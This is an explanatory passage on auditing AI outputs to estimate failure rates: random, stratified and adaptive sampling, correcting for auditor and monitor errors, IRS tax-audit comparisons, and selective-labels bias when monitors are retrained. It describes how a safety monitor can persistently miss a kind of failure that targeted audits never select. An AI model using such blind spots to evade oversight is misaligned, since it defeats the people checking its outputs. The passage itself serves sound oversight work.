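Suppose auditors use the mixed design to read 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, choosing one fifth of the 1,000 at random. They find six failures in the 800 highest-scoring outputs and one in the 200 drawn at random from the other 99,200. Each of the first six counts as one failure because auditors were certain to read it. The seventh had a 200 in 99,200 chance of being read, so it counts as 496 failures. The estimated total is 502 failures, or about 0.5% of outputs.

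Almost all of that estimate comes from one failure found in the random audits. The estimate would have been 6 if those audits had found no failures and 998 if they had found two.

For one failure in 200 random audits, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.013% to 2.75%. Applying those rates to the 99,200 outputs and adding the six failures gives a range of roughly 20 to 2,700 failures. A uniform audit of 1,000 outputs that found five failures would also give an estimate of 500, but with a range of about 160 to 1,160. The mixed design therefore gives a less precise estimate, but precision improves as random audits accumulate. After 30 days with the same results, the range for the daily average would be about 340 to 710.

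The results also give an estimate of T(0.8%), the monitor's true-positive rate, in live use. Six failures out of an estimated 502 is 1.2%, hardly better than the 0.8% that a random draw would catch. But if the true total is between 20 and 2,700, T(0.8%) is between 0.2% and about 30%. One day's audit cannot show whether the monitor is as good as monitor B or worse than chance.

### Correcting for auditors' mistakes

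So far this assumes that every verdict is right. Choi and colleagues show how to correct an estimate when human verdicts contain errors. If auditors recognise a share q of failures and wrongly reject a share f of benign outputs, the share they reject in a random sample is r = qp + f(1 − p), where p is the true failure rate. Rearranging gives

p = (r − f) / (q − f).

Wrong rejections matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 0.5% of outputs are failures, and auditors catch 80% of failures (q) and wrongly reject 1% of good outputs (f). They will reject 1.4% of outputs, nearly three times the true failure rate. These rejections are few enough that a team can have someone check each one again. Missed failures are harder to correct for because q is uncertain, and reading more outputs does not remove that uncertainty.

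Correcting for failures that auditors miss can raise an estimate substantially. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, uses random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report, then adjusts for what its examiners missed. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2024 that this adjustment raised the estimate for individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS had not analysed why the undetected amount was so large.

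### Sampling within bands of scores

Auditors can use suspicion scores and still give every output a chance of being audited. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the outputs into bands by score, audit a random sample from each band, and multiply each band's failure rate by its size to estimate how many failures it contains. Choi and colleagues point out that this works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because auditors use them only to group outputs.

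Failures in the low-scoring bands can affect the overall estimate more than their scores suggest. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on AI-labelled data in statistical research, says that researchers commonly check only the flagged records. In its application, the AI's label was about 95% precise, but errors among the unflagged records made the main estimate nearly 40% too low. The paper recommends reading every flagged or ambiguous record and a random sample of the rest.

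How to divide the audits depends on the aim. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 outputs are failures, with 300 of them in the top-scoring 5,000 outputs and 200 in the other 95,000. If auditors draw at random within each band, 1,000 audits give these results:

| Design | Audits in top band | Audits in lower band | Failures found, on average | Standard error of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | about 50 | about 950 | 5 | 222 |
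| Best for estimation | 214 | 786 | 15 | 174 |
| Mostly targeted | 800 | 200 | 48 | 310 |

The design in the middle row uses *Neyman allocation*, which gives each band a number of audits proportional to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the band's failure rate. With about 620 audits, it is as precise as uniform sampling with 1,000. The mostly targeted design finds over three times as many failures, but its estimate is much less precise because the lower band gets too few audits.

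Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which it got right. They grouped the answers into bands by the model's stated confidence and tested several ways of allocating audits among the bands. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of audits, and 2.46 points when each band got audits in proportion to its size. Equal allocation did badly because it put many audits in bands that contained few answers. Neyman allocation reached 2.41 points, but it requires knowing the failure rates in advance. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so even the two better allocations helped only modestly.

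Mohl and colleagues used stratified sampling to check their scanners. They aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each AI benchmark, then weighted the results by inverse probability. They could not collect the 100 confirmed flaws they wanted, and their intervals were wide. For example, one scanner's sensitivity to broken tools was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The human reviewers could also see the scanners' outputs, which may have influenced their verdicts.

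### Correcting the monitor's own count

Because a monitor scores every output, the failure rate can also be estimated by counting its flags and correcting for its known errors. The formula is the one for human mistakes, with the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates in place of q and f. When failures are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate substantially. If a monitor with a 60% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.3% of outputs, the estimated failure rate is 0.51%. If its false-positive rate is really 1.2%, the estimate falls to 0.17%. A test on 3,000 benign outputs could easily misstate the false-positive rate by that 0.2 percentage points.

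Correcting a model judge's error count with human labels rarely saves human work, even when errors are common. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs. The correction would have needed fewer human labels than a random audit in only six of them, even if the judge could make unlimited decisions for free. In a second test, with images, it would not have needed fewer labels for any pair.

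Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the instability by restricting a judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from a small set of human labels. They accept some bias in exchange for less random variation. When they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, the mean squared error fell by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

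### Adaptive audits

Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that auditors don't know at the start. In an *adaptive audit*, they use the results so far to set each upcoming output's chance of being audited. The estimate remains right on average if they give every output some chance, set that chance before seeing the output's verdict, and then use those chances to pick outputs at random.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine these draws with predictions from AI judges. In a simplified form of their method, an output with predicted failure probability m contributes m to the estimated total if nobody audits it. If someone does, it contributes

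m + (Y − m)/π,

where π was its chance of audit and Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a benign output. Suppose m is 2% and π is 10%. A benign output contributes 0.02 nine times out of ten and −0.18 otherwise, which averages to 0. A failure contributes 0.02 nine times out of ten and 9.82 otherwise, which averages to 1.

A bad prediction changes how widely these contributions vary but not their average. Whether the estimate is valid therefore depends on the random draw, and the judges affect only how many human labels are needed for a given precision. In simulations, Gao and colleagues' intervals remained reliable when the judges were biased, when their errors were highly correlated, and when they all failed on the same 8% of cases.

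The method audits an output more often when the human verdict is harder to predict. It rarely audits outputs that are almost certainly failures, because reading them would barely change the estimate of the failure rate, although someone trying to catch failures would read them first.

Auditors may also want to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fixed the number of audits in advance. If they keep checking it and stop when they like the result, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, updated during the audit, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value.

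Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, also use confidence sequences. They estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong, and their main case is 33,403 records of Kenyan wildlife that help determine conservation payments. Part of each draw is always uniform, and the rest favours large groups of records with uncertain labels. The two papers report these savings:

| Task | Human labels with adaptive audits | Human labels with comparison method | Saving |
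|---|---|---|---|
| *Gao and colleagues, compared with the best rival method* | | | |
| Agreement between an AI judge and people | 870 | 1,100 | 21% |
| Political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Misinformation in headlines | 616 | 742 | 17% |
| *Lin and colleagues, compared with uniform sampling* | | | |
| Wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 26% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10N) | 790 | 980 | 19% |
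| Larger image collection (ReImageNet) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 9% |
| Names in news text (CleanCoNLL) | 281 | 293 | 4% |

Gao and colleagues estimate their overall savings at roughly 10–25%. Much of the improvement in both papers comes from better calculation, not better selection. On the wildlife records, an older confidence sequence needed 4,021 audits with uniform sampling. Lin and colleagues' own method needed 814 with uniform sampling and 603 with adaptive selection. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulations, adaptive selection needed 10% fewer labels than uniform sampling, but selecting the cases on which the AI judges disagreed did much worse than uniform sampling.

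These experiments also estimated how often common things occur, with margins of error too wide to be useful for rare failures. Lin and colleagues aimed for plus or minus two percentage points. To estimate a failure rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, auditors would have to read a random sample of about 16,000 out of 100,000 outputs. Reducing that number by a quarter would still leave them about 12,000 to read.

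### Choosing tax returns to audit

The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate unpaid tax, and runs separate audits of targeted returns to recover money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could do both.

The simulation used random tax audits from 2006 to 2014 to represent all taxpayers. In each simulated year, a selection method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results a year later. A statistical model used 500 pieces of information about each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would find.

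The researchers' own method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, can select a few of the returns with the highest predictions outright. It groups returns into bins by predicted amount, picks bins at random, favouring riskier ones, and then picks a return at random within the bin. A setting controls how strongly the method favours risky returns. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the researchers could use inverse-probability weighting.

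| How the 600 returns were chosen | Extra tax found | Bias of estimate | Spread of estimates (standard deviation) | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| 90% highest, 10% random, estimated with the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| The same audits, estimated from the random 10% only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
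| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring precision | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

The version of Adaptive Bin Sampling that favoured precision found 3.2 times as much tax as random selection, but its estimates varied 1.7 times as widely. Choosing the highest predictions found slightly more tax, but the difference was within the margin of error and the estimates were badly biased.

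The most accurate estimates, counting both bias and spread, came from using the model with a tenth of the audits chosen at random. Their typical error was about 10%, compared with 15% for random selection alone. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes because nothing guarantees that the bias will be small. They could measure the bias only because they knew the true answer for every return.

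Tax errors are also far more common than serious AI failures may be. Nearly half of the random audits found errors of at least $200. If failures were rare, estimates from 600 audits would vary much more widely.

The IRS has begun using AI to help select a representative sample for its research audits and to identify returns that are likely to contain errors, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence May Help IRS Close Tax Gap*.

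### Retraining on audited outputs

A monitor retrained on score-targeted audits learns only from outputs that the previous monitor scored as suspicious. Lenders have the same problem, because they see whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model accepts only one kind of case, and every accepted case has the same outcome. Collecting more data from that model adds nothing about the cases it rejects.

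Suppose an AI system produces 50 failures a day of a kind that its monitor always scores too low for targeted audits to select. If the developers treat unaudited outputs as benign when they retrain the monitor, each day adds 50 examples that teach it such failures are harmless.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selection bias often fail when only selected cases are labeled, even if all the relevant information is recorded. For example, inverse-probability weighting cannot help with a kind of case that is never labeled.

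Random audits supply such labels, but slowly. If auditors read 200 outputs a day, drawn at random from the 99,200 outside the top 800, they would read one of these hidden failures about every ten days, so collecting 50 examples would take about 16 months.

The IRS trains its main risk score on the results of random research audits, not targeted ones. This avoids the feedback problem but discards a lot of information. Henderson and colleagues found that adding non-random data improved predictions. Gao and colleagues keep all the verdicts and weight each by the inverse of the output's chance of being audited, so that the training data resemble the whole stream of outputs. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) also corrects for each output's known chance of selection and reserves some of its labels for periodic audits, because prioritised audits distort what a system learns even before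 conditions change.

Once a random audit reveals a hidden failure, developers can look for more like it by searching the archive for similar outputs and having people check them. Failures found this way are useful for training, but auditors should leave them out of the estimated failure rate because they weren't sampled at random.
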